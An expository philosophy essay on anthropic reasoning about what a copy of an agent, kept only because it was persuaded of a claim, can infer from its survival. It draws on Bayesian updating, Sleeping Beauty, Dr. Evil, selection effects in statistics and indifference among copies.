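# Anthropic reasoning for a copied and filtered agent: what being a selected copy is evidence for

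## What is the problem of the copied and filtered agent?

Anthropic reasoning is the branch of epistemology concerned with what observers can infer from the fact that they exist and from where they find themselves. It began in cosmology, and philosophers later extended it to people who lose their memories or acquire duplicates. Suppose somebody copies an agent many times, the copies have different experiences, and only those that pass a test are kept. A copy that is kept has to decide what its own existence is evidence for, and what to make of any conviction it needed in order to survive.

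An experimenter makes 1,000 copies of a mind that thinks a certain claim, C, is equally likely to be true or false. Each copy then hears a different argument for C. Each argument has a 2% chance of persuading the copy that hears it if C is true, and a 0.5% chance if C is false. (The first figure is higher on the ordinary assumption that true claims tend to have better arguments.) Given whether C is true, the copies' reactions are independent of each other. The experimenter then deletes every unpersuaded copy and keeps all the others, which leaves 20 copies on average if C is true and 5 if C is false. You are one of the remaining copies. You know how the experiment works, but not how many other copies are left, and the argument you heard seems good to you. How confident in C should you be?

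The *filter* is the rule that decides which copies stay, and *survivors* are the copies that pass it. Two conflicting answers readily come to mind when a survivor asks what its survival is evidence for.

One answer is that your having survived the filter is no evidence for C. With a thousand attempts, some copy was bound to end up persuaded whether or not C is true, and any such copy would now be in your position, impressed by what it had heard. An experimenter who wanted a few firm believers in a falsehood could have used the same method to produce them.

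The other answer is that your survival is considerable evidence for C. You might not have been persuaded, but you were, and your argument was four times as likely to persuade you if C is true as if it is false. It is hard to see why 999 other conversations that you took no part in should change how strong that evidence is.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

We can measure how far apart these answers are by stating them as *credences*, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. The original mind, for example, has credence 1/2 in C. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024), a mathematical treatment of puzzles about duplicated observers, uses the word for the probabilities that such an observer *should* use, and we use it the same way here. The experimenter kept the survivor because it was persuaded of C, so it may well feel 99% sure of C, but we can't infer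 from that how sure it should be.

Bayes' rule describes how credence should change when new evidence, E, comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the credence for a claim divided by the credence against it. A credence of 1/2 is odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

odds on C after learning E = odds on C before × (probability of E if C is true ÷ probability of E if C is false)

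The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a mechanic thinks there is a 20% chance that a car's alternator is faulty, which is odds of 1 to 4. A warning light comes on in 90% of cars with the fault and in 15% of cars without it. If the light is on, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.15 = 6, so the odds become 6 to 4 and the mechanic's credence rises to 60%. The update depends only on this ratio, so even a very improbable event should leave the odds unchanged if it is equally improbable under both hypotheses, because the ratio is then 1.

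The two answers about C come from two different choices of E. The first is "at least one argument persuaded its hearer". If C is false, the chance that all 1,000 arguments fail is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so E has a probability of 99.3%. If C is true, the chance that they all fail is about two in a billion, so E is almost certain. The likelihood ratio is about 1.007, which raises credence in C from 0.5 to 0.502. The second choice of E is "my argument persuaded me". Its probability is 2% if C is true and 0.5% if C is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and credence in C rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

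The arithmetic is right in both cases, and Bayes' rule can't settle which is correct, because it takes E as given. The two sides disagree about whether "my argument persuaded me" is evidence that had a 2% chance of occurring, when no copy could remain to report the opposite.

### Evidence about the world and evidence about oneself

The word "my" matters in the second version of E because it makes the statement self-locating. A *self-locating belief* is a belief about who, where or when one is. Most such beliefs are ordinary. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) gives the examples of learning the time from a watch and one's location from a street sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells an example from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with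 the torn sack, until he realized that he was the shopper. Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

David Lewis offered a purer case in 1979. Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, so each is ignorant of something that isn't a fact about the world.

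Philosophers model this with *centred worlds*. A possible world is a complete way things might be, including whether C is true and which arguments worked, but it doesn't specify which copy you are. A centred world is a possible world with an individual and a time marked, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. If C is true in a world and only copies 12, 380 and 951 found their arguments persuasive, that world corresponds to a thousand centred worlds just after the copying, one for each copy you might be, and to three after the deletions. A survivor has to assign some total credence to the worlds in which C is true and divide each world's share among the copies in it.

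Liao (2012), in *What Are Centered Worlds?*, argues that the usual definition of a centered world has problems in exotic cases where an individual and a time fail to pick out a single position. These problems do not arise for copies that are separate individuals, each with one stream of experience. Liao also argues that Lewis, who generally gets the credit for the definition, did not hold it.

Lewis expected that replacing ordinary worlds with centred ones would change very little in decision theory, but it has changed more than he expected. Under standard Bayesian updating, an agent never gives up a certainty. This works for permanent facts such as the atomic number of lead, but not for beliefs such as "it is not yet noon", which become false as time passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general consensus that the standard rules need amending or supplementing, and describes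 several competing repairs. A mind about to be copied faces the same problem, because it is certain that there is only one of it and should no longer be certain of this after the copying.

*Third-person evidence* is anything an onlooker could record in a log, such as "copy 380 found its argument persuasive" or "three copies remain". *First-person evidence* is what an observer learns about its own place among the entries. An observer could have the complete log and still not know which copy it is. Tegmark (2009) illustrates this in *Many Worlds in Context* with clones who wake in rooms numbered with ten-digit strings of 0s and 1s. A person who knew everything about the cloning in advance still could not have predicted which number she would see, and to each clone the digits on the door look like the result of ten coin tosses.

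People disagree about whether there is a fact there to predict. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) set out a debate between a realist and an idealist about physics. Part of the idealist's case concerns a sleeper whom somebody has promised to scan and simulate in many slightly altered versions. Should the sleeper expect to wake up in the simulation, and if so, as which version? Physics describes one person now and many somewhat different people later, and on the standard view there is no further fact to assign a probability to. The idealist replies that the question plainly makes sense to the person about to fall asleep. No experiment could settle the dispute, because an onlooker would have nothing to check the sleeper's probabilities against.

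Unlike the sleeper's copies, the copies in the running case each heard a different argument, so a survivor can call itself, say, "the copy that heard argument 380" instead of "I". The log could then record that "the copy that heard argument 380 found it persuasive". Removing the first person this way does not remove the puzzle, or at least not so quickly. An onlooker who picks number 380 beforehand, looks it up and finds that it survived has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Another onlooker might ask the experimenter to name some copy that survived and be told "380". Both have learned the same thing about copy 380, but it is far from obvious that they should draw the same conclusion. A survivor has to work out which onlooker it resembles.

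### Where the questions come from

Physicists worked on this kind of problem first. Paul Dirac noticed rough numerical matches between physical constants and seemingly unrelated features of the cosmos, and inferred that gravity must weaken as the universe expands. In 1961 Robert Dicke gave a less dramatic explanation, that the matches hold at the sort of time when observers can exist to notice them. Later work went against Dirac's prediction. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter turned Dicke's reasoning into a general rule, which he named the anthropic principle, in a 1973 talk. *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"* (2021) records that he gave the talk at a celebration of Copernicus's 500th birthday. Roughly, the principle is that what observers can expect to see is limited by the conditions they need to exist.

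Carter (2004), in *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, presents the anthropic principle as a compromise between two mistakes. One is to treat our surroundings as a fair sample of all space and time. The other is to give no prior probability to any position but our own, in which case our observations can tell us nothing about the rest of the universe. Carter instead spreads the probability evenly over all observers sufficiently like ourselves. The name is unfortunate, since the principle is not specifically about human beings. The philosopher John Leslie, who did much to explain it, stresses in *Anthropic Prediction* that it covers non-human observers as well. Nick Bostrom's chapter *Anthropic Principles* quotes Leslie's good reply to the complaint that the principle is a mere tautology: it is also a tautology that three fours make twelve, but it helps to explain why you should keep out of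 a wood that three groups of four lions entered and only eleven lions left.

The chapter comes from Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), which made a general subject of observation selection effects, the biases that arise because every observation needs an observer in the right place to make it. One of the book's first examples divides people in much the way the running case does. It concerns whether the evolution of intelligent life on Earth suggests that such life evolves easily on planets like ours. Bostrom thinks it does not, because as long as life was likely to arise somewhere, observers would find themselves on a planet where it had, however rare such planets are. He imagines asking every intelligent species in the cosmos whether life evolved on its planet too. All of them would say yes, and unless we knew how many had answered, or how many planets there were, we would learn nothing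 about how easily life evolves. Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White object that the fact to explain is that life evolved on *this* planet, which is more probable if life evolves easily.

"Some planet" and "this planet" correspond closely to "some copy" and "this copy", but an unpersuaded copy existed and was given its argument before the experimenter deleted it, while nobody ever existed on a planet where life never started. "I could have been unpersuaded" therefore has a more literal meaning than "I could have evolved on a barren planet", and anyone who applies Bostrom's verdict to the copies needs to show that this difference doesn't matter.

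The other founding text is Elga (2000), *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, which describes a person whom researchers put to sleep for two days. They toss a fair coin and wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, giving her a drug after each waking to make her forget it. When she first wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Elga presents an argument for 1/2, that the coin is fair and she has learned nothing she didn't already expect to learn, and an argument for 1/3, that over many repetitions only a third of the wakings would follow heads. Elga defends 1/3 and concludes that a perfectly rational person can change her credence in a fact about the world without acquiring any new information about the world, simply because her own position has become relevant to it. The debate continues, and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*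 (2026) also arrives at 1/3 in a discussion of quantum mechanics and black holes. Much of the later literature concerns whether existing as an observer at all favours hypotheses on which there are more observers.

### A concrete version: testing brain emulations

Sleeping Beauty and the cosmologists' observers never have to pass a test. The best description of copies that do is in an essay on a different subject, Shulman (2010). *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* asks what the owners of software that reproduces a particular human brain could gain from copying and deleting it at will. They could improve training by putting thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of education, testing them all, building the next generation from those that did best, and deleting the others. They could also make copies they trusted. To do this, they would run psychological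 tests and staged situations on copies of a saved emulation and inspect the software directly. Once satisfied of its loyalties, they could run as many copies of that saved state as they liked, deleting each before its values had time to drift. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the benefits of shared values would cover their costs on a large scale, given the expense of detecting and removing differences and how much copies gain by adapting to different jobs. Their dispute is about economics, and neither asks what a copy should believe on learning that it comes from a state that passed. The running case combines parts of both schemes. Its copies have different experiences, as in the training scheme, but the experimenter tests what they have come to believe. A survivor who wants to know whether C is true therefore has to start from a belief that was the reason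 it was kept.

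## How does the way evidence was selected change what it shows?

Much ordinary evidence is filtered before anyone sees it, and the mistakes this causes are easier to spot in cases without copies. In the classic example, which the physicist Arthur Eddington gave in 1939, someone fishes a lake with a net, and every fish in the catch is longer than six inches. This seems to support the hypothesis that all the fish in the lake are that long, until we learn that smaller fish can escape through the holes in the net. *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief* (Bradley 2012) starts from this case. The catch shows a *selection effect*, meaning that one of its features comes from how the fisherman collected it and not from the lake.

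The philosopher Elliott Sober gives a numerical version, which Bradley (2007) discusses in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*. The catch is 50 fish, all longer than ten inches. One hypothesis is that all the fish in the lake are longer than ten inches, and the other is that only half of them are. If the 50 fish are a random sample from a large lake, the first hypothesis gives this catch a probability of 1 and the second gives it (1/2)^50, so the likelihood ratio is about 10^15. Now suppose the net can't hold anything shorter than ten inches, and the fisherman left it in the water until it contained 50 fish. Both hypotheses then give the catch a probability of 1, so the ratio is 1. The catch still shows that the lake has at least 50 long fish, but it can't help us choose between the two hypotheses.

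### One small ball, two procedures

Bradley uses the example of an urn. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, they put one big ball and one small ball in the urn. If it lands heads, they put in only one ball, and a second fair toss decides whether it is big or small. A ball then comes out of the urn, and it is small. How confident should we be that the first toss landed tails?

Suppose first that the ball came out through a large hole after a good shake, so every ball in the urn had the same chance of coming out. Bradley calls this a *random procedure*. The chance of getting the small ball was 1/2 if the coin landed tails, and the chance that the only ball was small was also 1/2 if it landed heads. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so credence in tails stays at 1/2.

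Now suppose the hole is too narrow for a big ball. This procedure is *biased towards* small balls, which in Bradley's usage means that if there is a small ball in the urn, a small ball is certain to come out. The probability that a small ball comes out is now 1 if the coin landed tails and still 1/2 if it landed heads, so credence in tails rises to 2/3. The same procedure could also have lowered that credence, because if we shake the urn and nothing comes out, there is no small ball inside and the coin must have landed heads.

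Selection can be more or less biased. For example, if a small ball has a 75% chance of coming out before a big one, the likelihood ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5, and credence in tails rises to 0.6.

The contents of the urn also matter. In a second version, a small ball always goes into the urn on heads, so the urn contains a small ball however the coin lands. Drawing a small ball at random now favours heads, because on tails a big ball might have been drawn. The table gives the credence in tails after a small ball is drawn.

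| | Heads: one ball, big or small | Heads: one ball, always small |
|---|---|---|
| Random procedure | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Procedure biased towards small balls | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Bradley assigns a disputed problem about self-locating belief to each of the four cells, including Sleeping Beauty and the question of whether there are many universes. Bradley argues that selection effects make all four problems difficult. The claim is controversial, and Bradley grants that talk of a procedure is only a metaphor in such cases, where nobody actually draws an observer from an urn.

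### Monty Hall with two hosts

The Monty Hall problem shows that the same observation can require different conclusions, depending on the procedure that produced it. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host opens door 3, which has a goat behind it, and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2.

In 600 games, the contestant picks door 1 and the car is behind each door 200 times. The host knows where the car is and always avoids it, so the host has to open door 3 in the 200 games where the car is behind door 2. When the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others, and a host who decides by tossing a coin opens door 3 in 100 of those games. Door 3 therefore opens on a goat in 300 games, and switching wins 200 of them, or 2/3.

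Another host doesn't know where the car is and always tosses a coin to choose between doors 2 and 3. This host opens door 3 in 100 games with the car behind door 1, 100 with it behind door 2, and 100 with it behind door 3. The last 100 games are spoiled because the host reveals the car. In the other 200, door 3 reveals a goat, and switching wins 100 of them, or 1/2.

The first host was bound to reveal a goat and the second was not, but a guaranteed goat doesn't by itself determine how often switching wins. Suppose a producer throws away every recording in which the second host reveals the car. Viewers of the broadcast games now always see a goat with either host, yet switching still wins 2/3 of the time with the first host and 1/2 with the second. The contestant had picked a wrong door in every discarded game, so in the second host's remaining games the contestant picked the car half the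 time instead of a third of the time. A viewer who knows about the producer learns nothing from seeing a goat, but does learn something from the fact that the game was broadcast. The first of the two answers in the running case relied on the thought that no unpersuaded copy could be left to report a failure, which this example shows can't settle the matter alone.

### Making the procedure part of the evidence

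Bradley (2010), in *Confirmation in a Branching World*, draws the general lesson that we should update on "I learned E by procedure *p*" and not just on E. In terms of odds:

odds on C after = odds on C before × (probability that this procedure shows me E if C is true ÷ probability that it shows me E if C is false)

Bayesians often ignore the procedure by which they learned their evidence E, and Bradley points out that this amounts to assuming they would learn E whenever E was true. The assumption is harmless for someone looking at a single die, who will see a six if and only if the die shows one. It fails when someone chooses which of several true things to report, as an advocate does with arguments.

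Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, describe the mistake as working in too small a space of possibilities. The "naive" space for the Monty Hall problem contains only the three places where the car could be. The "sophisticated" space also contains what the host does in each case. Ordinary conditioning gives the right answer there, but we may not know enough about the host to fill that space in. The figure of 2/3 assumes that the host tosses a coin when the rules allow either of two doors to be opened, but the host may have a favourite door. If the host opens door 3 whenever the rules allow it, seeing door 3 open makes switching an even bet. If the host opens door 3 only when there is no alternative, switching is certain to win.

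We can ignore how a message was selected and safely use the naive space when the message is equally probable under every possibility it leaves open. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*. (The message is "coarse" because it narrows down the truth without giving it exactly.) *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) has an example where the condition fails. Somebody rolls a die and tells you either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6, tossing a coin to choose when both are true. If you hear "between 1 and 4", the correct probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, because a roll of 1 or 2 always produces this message, while a roll of 3 or 4 produces it only half the time. The naive method gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4.

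Coarsening at random always holds when the possible messages don't overlap, as with "odd" and "even". It also holds if the speaker decides what to report on without regard to the answer, for instance by tossing a coin to choose between reporting odd or even and reporting high or low. The ignorant host chooses a door this way, so "There is a goat behind door 3" has a probability of 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, and the naive answer of 1/2 is correct. With the knowing host the probabilities are 1/2 and 1. This host can't make the condition hold for both doors by changing habits. For door 3 to meet it, the host would have to open door 3 every time the car was behind door 1, and then opening door 2 would show that the car was behind door 3. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that coarsening at random holds fairly rarely outside certain special settings.

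If we have to take account of how we learned E, it seems we also have to take account of how we learned about the procedure, and so on in an infinite regress. Bradley raises this problem but is not certain how to solve it. The running case avoids it by stipulating that the survivors know how the experiment works.

### Do Bayesians need to correct for selection?

Statisticians have argued for decades about what to believe when somebody reports a result because it was striking. Classical, or frequentist, statisticians judge a method by how often it would go wrong over many repetitions. If a laboratory tries 20 useless drugs using a test with a 5% rate of false alarms, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one, so by that standard a laboratory that reports only its best result has to make a correction. Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian doesn't have to, because the Bayesian has already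 conditioned on the data, including whatever led to their selection. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020) quotes his conclusion that "no further adjustment for selection is required".

*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) shows how picking the highest scorer can leave the best estimate of its true effect unchanged. A pharmacologist measures ten compounds and picks the one with the highest score. The true effects vary around zero with a variance of 1, and each measurement adds an error with a variance of 4, so the best estimate of a compound's true effect is a fifth of its score. Senn simulated 1,000 batches of ten compounds, taking a compound at random from half of the batches and the highest scorer from the other half. The slope of the line relating true effects to scores was 0.19 in the first group and 0.20 in the second. A compound that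 scores 5 therefore has an expected effect of about 1, whether it was the best of ten or the only one measured. Dividing by five already corrects for the exaggeration in high scores.

*Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection: Fact or Fiction?* (Harville 2022) explores an alternative that does correct for selection. It uses the probability of the data among cases that pass the filter. Suppose a trial has a 60% chance of a positive result if a drug works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The ordinary likelihood ratio for a positive result is 6. But if journals publish only positive results, a published result is certain to be positive whether or not the drug works, so the corrected ratio is 1. Harville notes that the correction can also be described as a change to the prior, the credences held before the data came in. Here it lowers the odds that the drug works from even to 1 to 6, and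 the positive result then brings them back to even.

The two methods lead to the two answers a survivor might give about C, and which one is right depends on how the data were produced. The corrected ratio is right if a laboratory repeats its trial until it gets a positive result and publishes only that one, because it would eventually have got a positive result with any drug. The ordinary ratio is right if the laboratory runs one trial and would have published nothing had the trial failed.

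Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, illustrates the contrast with students. Their abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, an exam measures ability with an error whose standard deviation is also 1, and colleges admit everybody who scores above 0. If a college professor's student scored 1, the best prediction of that student's ability is 0.5, with no correction for the admissions filter. Yekutieli then considers a schoolteacher who predicts a school student's ability, but only ever from a passing score. Rasines and Young describe this kind of case as one where the ability stays fixed and new scores come in until one passes. It is as if the student could resit the exam any number of times and show the teacher only the pass. A score of 1 now supports a prediction of only about 0.1, because a weak student would eventually have passed too.

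*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) states the professor's half of this as a theorem, that the corrected and uncorrected answers are the same when the filter acts on the unknown quantity and the data together. This doesn't quite end the dispute, and *Sampling models for selective inference* (2025) still presents the frequentist and Bayesian positions as opposed. Rasines and Young object that we often can't tell which of the two processes produced a given quantity, and they recommend correcting to be safe.

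Selection also makes a bad prior much more misleading. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 measurements of the kind that geneticists make, picked out the 932 most striking, and calculated a range for each that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. With the correct prior, 95.3% of the selected ranges contained it. With a prior that treated all values as equally likely, 95.1% of the ranges in the whole set contained the true value, but only 65.4% of the selected ones did. Commenting on a later article by Senn, Dawid similarly warned that selection can enormously increase how much the answer depends on the prior.

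### When a filter adds no information

We can now work out exactly what a filter contributes. Let D be the data and K the fact that the data passed the filter and were kept. The probability of getting both, if C is true, is P(D | C) × P(K | D, C), where the vertical bar means "given". The same goes for C being false, so Bayes' rule becomes:

odds on C after D and K = odds on C before × [P(D | C) ÷ P(D | not C)] × [P(K | D, C) ÷ P(K | D, not C)]

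The first fraction in square brackets is the ordinary likelihood ratio for the data, and the second is the filter's entire effect. If these data are equally likely to be kept whether C is true or false, the second fraction is 1, so somebody who already has the data learns nothing more about C from hearing that the data passed the filter.

Suppose that ten laboratories each test the drug from the earlier example once, with a 60% chance of a positive result if the drug works and 10% if it doesn't. You start out thinking the drug is equally likely to work or not. You decide in advance to follow laboratory 3, and it reports a positive result, which raises your credence that the drug works to 6/7, or about 86%. You then hear that a journal has published that result. If the journal publishes every positive result it receives, the chance of publication, given a positive result, was 1 whether or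 not the drug works, so the condition holds and your credence should stay at 86%. The journal is a *keep-all filter*, one that keeps everything that passes the test.

A different journal has room for only one paper, and the editor picks at random among the positive results. This is a *quota filter*, which keeps a fixed number of the things that pass. If the drug works, about six laboratories will compete for the space, and laboratory 3 has a 17% chance of getting it. If the drug doesn't work, laboratory 3 may well be the only candidate, and its chance is 65%. The second fraction is now about 0.26, and hearing of the publication should lower your credence that the drug works from 86% to 61%. Although the editor has no private knowledge of whether the drug works, publication is evidence that it doesn't, because it suggests that laboratory 3 had little competition.

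The same condition explains a contrast that Senn (2013) draws in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*. Choosing the best of ten different compounds needs no correction if their effects are independent and we know how such effects are distributed, because the other nine scores then give no information about the winner's true effect. Suppose instead that someone takes 200 measurements of a single compound, splits them at random into ten groups of 20, and reports the group with the highest average. All ten averages now depend on the same true effect, and so does the chance that an average of a given size beats the other nine. The condition therefore fails, and even a Bayesian has to allow for the selection.

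The two onlookers who learn that copy 380 found its argument persuasive should update differently. For the one who picked the number beforehand, the experimenter's rule is a keep-all filter, so the likelihood ratio is still 4. The other asked for the number of some surviving copy. If the experimenter chose a survivor at random, the answer "380" is about as likely if C is false as if it is true. This onlooker has learned little more than that some copy survived, and their credence in C should hardly move from 1/2. If the experimenter always names the lowest-numbered survivor, the answer "380" means that the first 379 arguments all failed. That is strong evidence against C, and the onlooker's credence should fall to about 1%. A survivor knows the filter as well as any onlooker does, but it neither picked a number in advance nor asked for one, so it can't use any of these calculations until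 it has some way of assigning credence to being copy 380.

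## How should a copy divide its belief among the copies it might be?

Suppose a survivor sees a list showing that copies 12, 380 and 951 are the only ones left, but it doesn't know its own number. It would naturally give a credence of 1/3 to being each of them. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must do this, or even should. This question is only about how to divide credence among the copies within that world, not how much credence the world itself should get.

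### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Elga defends the even split with a story in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. They have put an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate has the same experiences as Dr. Evil at every moment, so he is reading the message too. They will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows these messages are always true, and he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. Should Dr. Evil surrender?

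Dr. Evil may want to reply that he remembers being Dr. Evil, so the threat must be to somebody else. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he doesn't remember waking earlier, but this is no reason to think it is 1:00, because he won't remember an earlier waking at 2:00 either. We should normally trust our memories, but they can't help answer a question if they would be the same whatever the answer was. Dr. Evil can still rely on his memories to know what happened to Dr. Evil, but not to know whether he is Dr. Evil.

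Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should give credence 1/2 to being the duplicate, and should surrender. Under the general principle, *indifference among copies*, a copy should give equal credence to being each of the copies within one world that share its subjective state. Copies share a subjective state if their experiences and apparent memories feel exactly the same to them.

The words "within one world" make the principle much more believable. Without them, you would have to think it as likely that you are a brain in a vat, in some other possible world where scientists are deceiving you, as that you are the person you seem to be. Elga calls that claim absurd. Because of the restriction, the principle also doesn't determine how a survivor should divide its credence between worlds where C is true and worlds where C is false.

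Elga is uneasy that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all in his subjective state, and arranging for each to be tortured if it *did* surrender. He would then have to think he was probably one of the brains, so he would refuse to surrender. The Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, Dr. Evil could respond with millions, and the fate of the Earth would depend on who made more.

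### The argument from a coin toss

Elga also offers an argument for the principle. While a man called Al is asleep, researchers make a duplicate of him, and the two wake up in the same subjective state. To show that Al should be undecided about which of them he is, Elga adds a toss of a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss makes no difference to the duplication. Elga then makes three claims about Al's credence in heads when he wakes:

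1. It should be 10%.
2. It should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al.
3. It should stay at 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The table shows what follows if Al is undecided about who he is, and what follows if he puts some trust in his memories and is 80% sure that he is Al.

| | Undecided | 80% sure he is Al |
|---|---|---|
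| Heads, and he is Al | 5% | 8% |
| Heads, and he is the duplicate | 5% | 2% |
| Tails, and he is Al | 45% | 72% |
| Tails, and he is the duplicate | 45% | 18% |
| Credence in heads after learning the information in claim 3 | 10% | 31% |

Both columns are consistent with the first two claims, but only the undecided Al satisfies the third. If all three claims are true, Al has to split his credence evenly. (The 31% is 8 ÷ (8 + 18).)

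Elga supports the third claim with another version of the case. The researchers make the duplicate and toss the coin, but they wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, and they put the other in a coma. Whoever wakes up has exactly the information in claim 3. Al thought heads was 10% likely when he went to bed, and he knew that someone would wake up in this state however the coin landed. Elga infers that he learns nothing about the coin by waking up, so his credence in heads should still be 10%. If whoever woke up trusted his memories completely, he would be sure that he was Al and therefore sure of heads. Al could predict this the night before, even though tails is nine times as likely.

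Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that this is circular, because the 10% answer in the coma case is justified only for somebody who already accepts indifference among copies. The right-hand column shows why. If Al starts out 80% sure of who he is, he does learn something about the coin by waking up, and anyone who denies this is just rejecting his starting point. That starting point may well be unreasonable, since it is hard to see what would justify his extra confidence. But in that case the symmetry between the two copies justifies the even split, and the coin adds no further support.

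### Treating copies alike without giving each a half

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, accepts that Al should treat the two possibilities alike but denies that he should give each a credence of 1/2. The objection relies on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that goes back to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots a probability of 1/37. Nobody has that sort of reason to give an exact probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Al has no such reason in the case of "I am Al" either. We can represent Al's state of mind with a range of probabilities instead of one number, for example from 0.2 to 0.8. If "I am the duplicate" has the same range, Al favours neither possibility.

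This also gives Weatherson a reply to the coma case. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows this, so she thinks there is a 1/6 chance that he rolled a two, but she has no idea how good any of the horses are. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win. She now knows that he rolled a two if and only if horse 2 won the race, so her credence about the die becomes as vague as her credence about the horse. Similarly, when Al wakes up, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. He has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it at exactly 10%.

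Weatherson also argues that indifference fails when there are infinitely many copies. In his example, Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of Morgan and gives each a serial number. Under indifference, Morgan must give every number the same probability, which has to be 0 because infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. But she is certain that she has one of the numbers, and in standard probability theory the probabilities of the separate numbers should add up to that certainty. The problem doesn't arise when an experimenter makes exactly 1,000 copies, so the objection about uncertainty matters more for our survivor.

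However, a range is less useful than a number to someone who has to act. An agent whose credence in being Al runs from 0.2 to 0.8 can't say whether an even bet on it is a good one. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) make a similar point in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* against people who would rather say they don't know the probabilities. If a tornado is coming and you have to choose which way to run, you need to make the best estimate you can.

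### Counting correct predictions

Azhar and his co-authors are interested in cosmology. A large enough universe may contain many observers exactly like us, and we couldn't tell from a theory of the whole universe which of them we are. Their basic unit is the *observer-instant*, an observer at a particular time, because what an observer knows changes from moment to moment. The observer's *subjective state* is everything she believes about herself and her surroundings, true or false, including what she seems to remember. Under their Principle of Self-Locating Indifference, she calculates probabilities as if her observer-instant were a random choice from all those the theory predicts in the same subjective state. The principle also gives more weight to universes that contain more such observer-instants, but within one universe it amounts to indifference among copies.

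Azhar and colleagues appeal to how many observers will get things right, rather than to a coin toss. In an example they borrow from the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin, everyone at a conference is wearing a hat, and 80% of the hats are white. Each person can see every hat but their own, and has to bet £100 on the colour of their own hat. If they all assume they are typical and bet on white, 80% of them win, compared with about half if they bet at random. After 20 such conferences, 99.7% of the people who always bet on white are ahead.

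The same reasoning applies to scientific measurements. Suppose many observers in the same subjective state measure a constant of nature, with a typical error of 1%. Those who treat their measurement as typical have a 95% chance of an estimate within 2% of the true value. That chance falls to about three in a million billion for observers who assume they are special in a way that makes their measurements 10% too high on average, and correct for it. Azhar and colleagues conclude that assuming typicality maximises the expected fraction of observers who draw correct conclusions.

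The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki have called this kind of reasoning a "selection fallacy". No physical process picked us at random from a pool of observers, so in their view we can't calculate as if one had. Azhar and colleagues reply with a thought experiment about five clones who wake up in identical rooms, numbered 1 to 5 in the order the clones were created. The experimenters also gave each clone a second number from 1 to 5, using a fair 120-sided die with one side for each possible ordering. The clones know neither number. Only the second is random, but a bet on either is worth the same, because if all five clones make the same guess, one wins and four lose.

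The experimenters then clone each clone five times, and so on for 100 rounds. In every round each clone bets on both of its numbers, winning $10 for a correct guess and losing $1 for a wrong one. At the end, 99.77% of the clones have made money on their room numbers, and the same share have made money on their random numbers. If the experimenters gave the clones both lists of numbers unlabeled, the clones couldn't work out which was which, even by pooling all their records.

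This is a good answer to the claim that a probability needs a random process behind it, but it doesn't show that the clones must divide their credence evenly among the rooms. A clone in any room has a 1/5 chance of each random number, so a clone who was sure for no reason that it was in room 3 should still give each random number 1/5. It could consistently treat its room number and its random number differently. The objection to this clone has to be that if all five reasoned the same way, four would be wrong. That is a strong objection if we care equally about how often each clone is right.

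### Pure and superficial uncertainty

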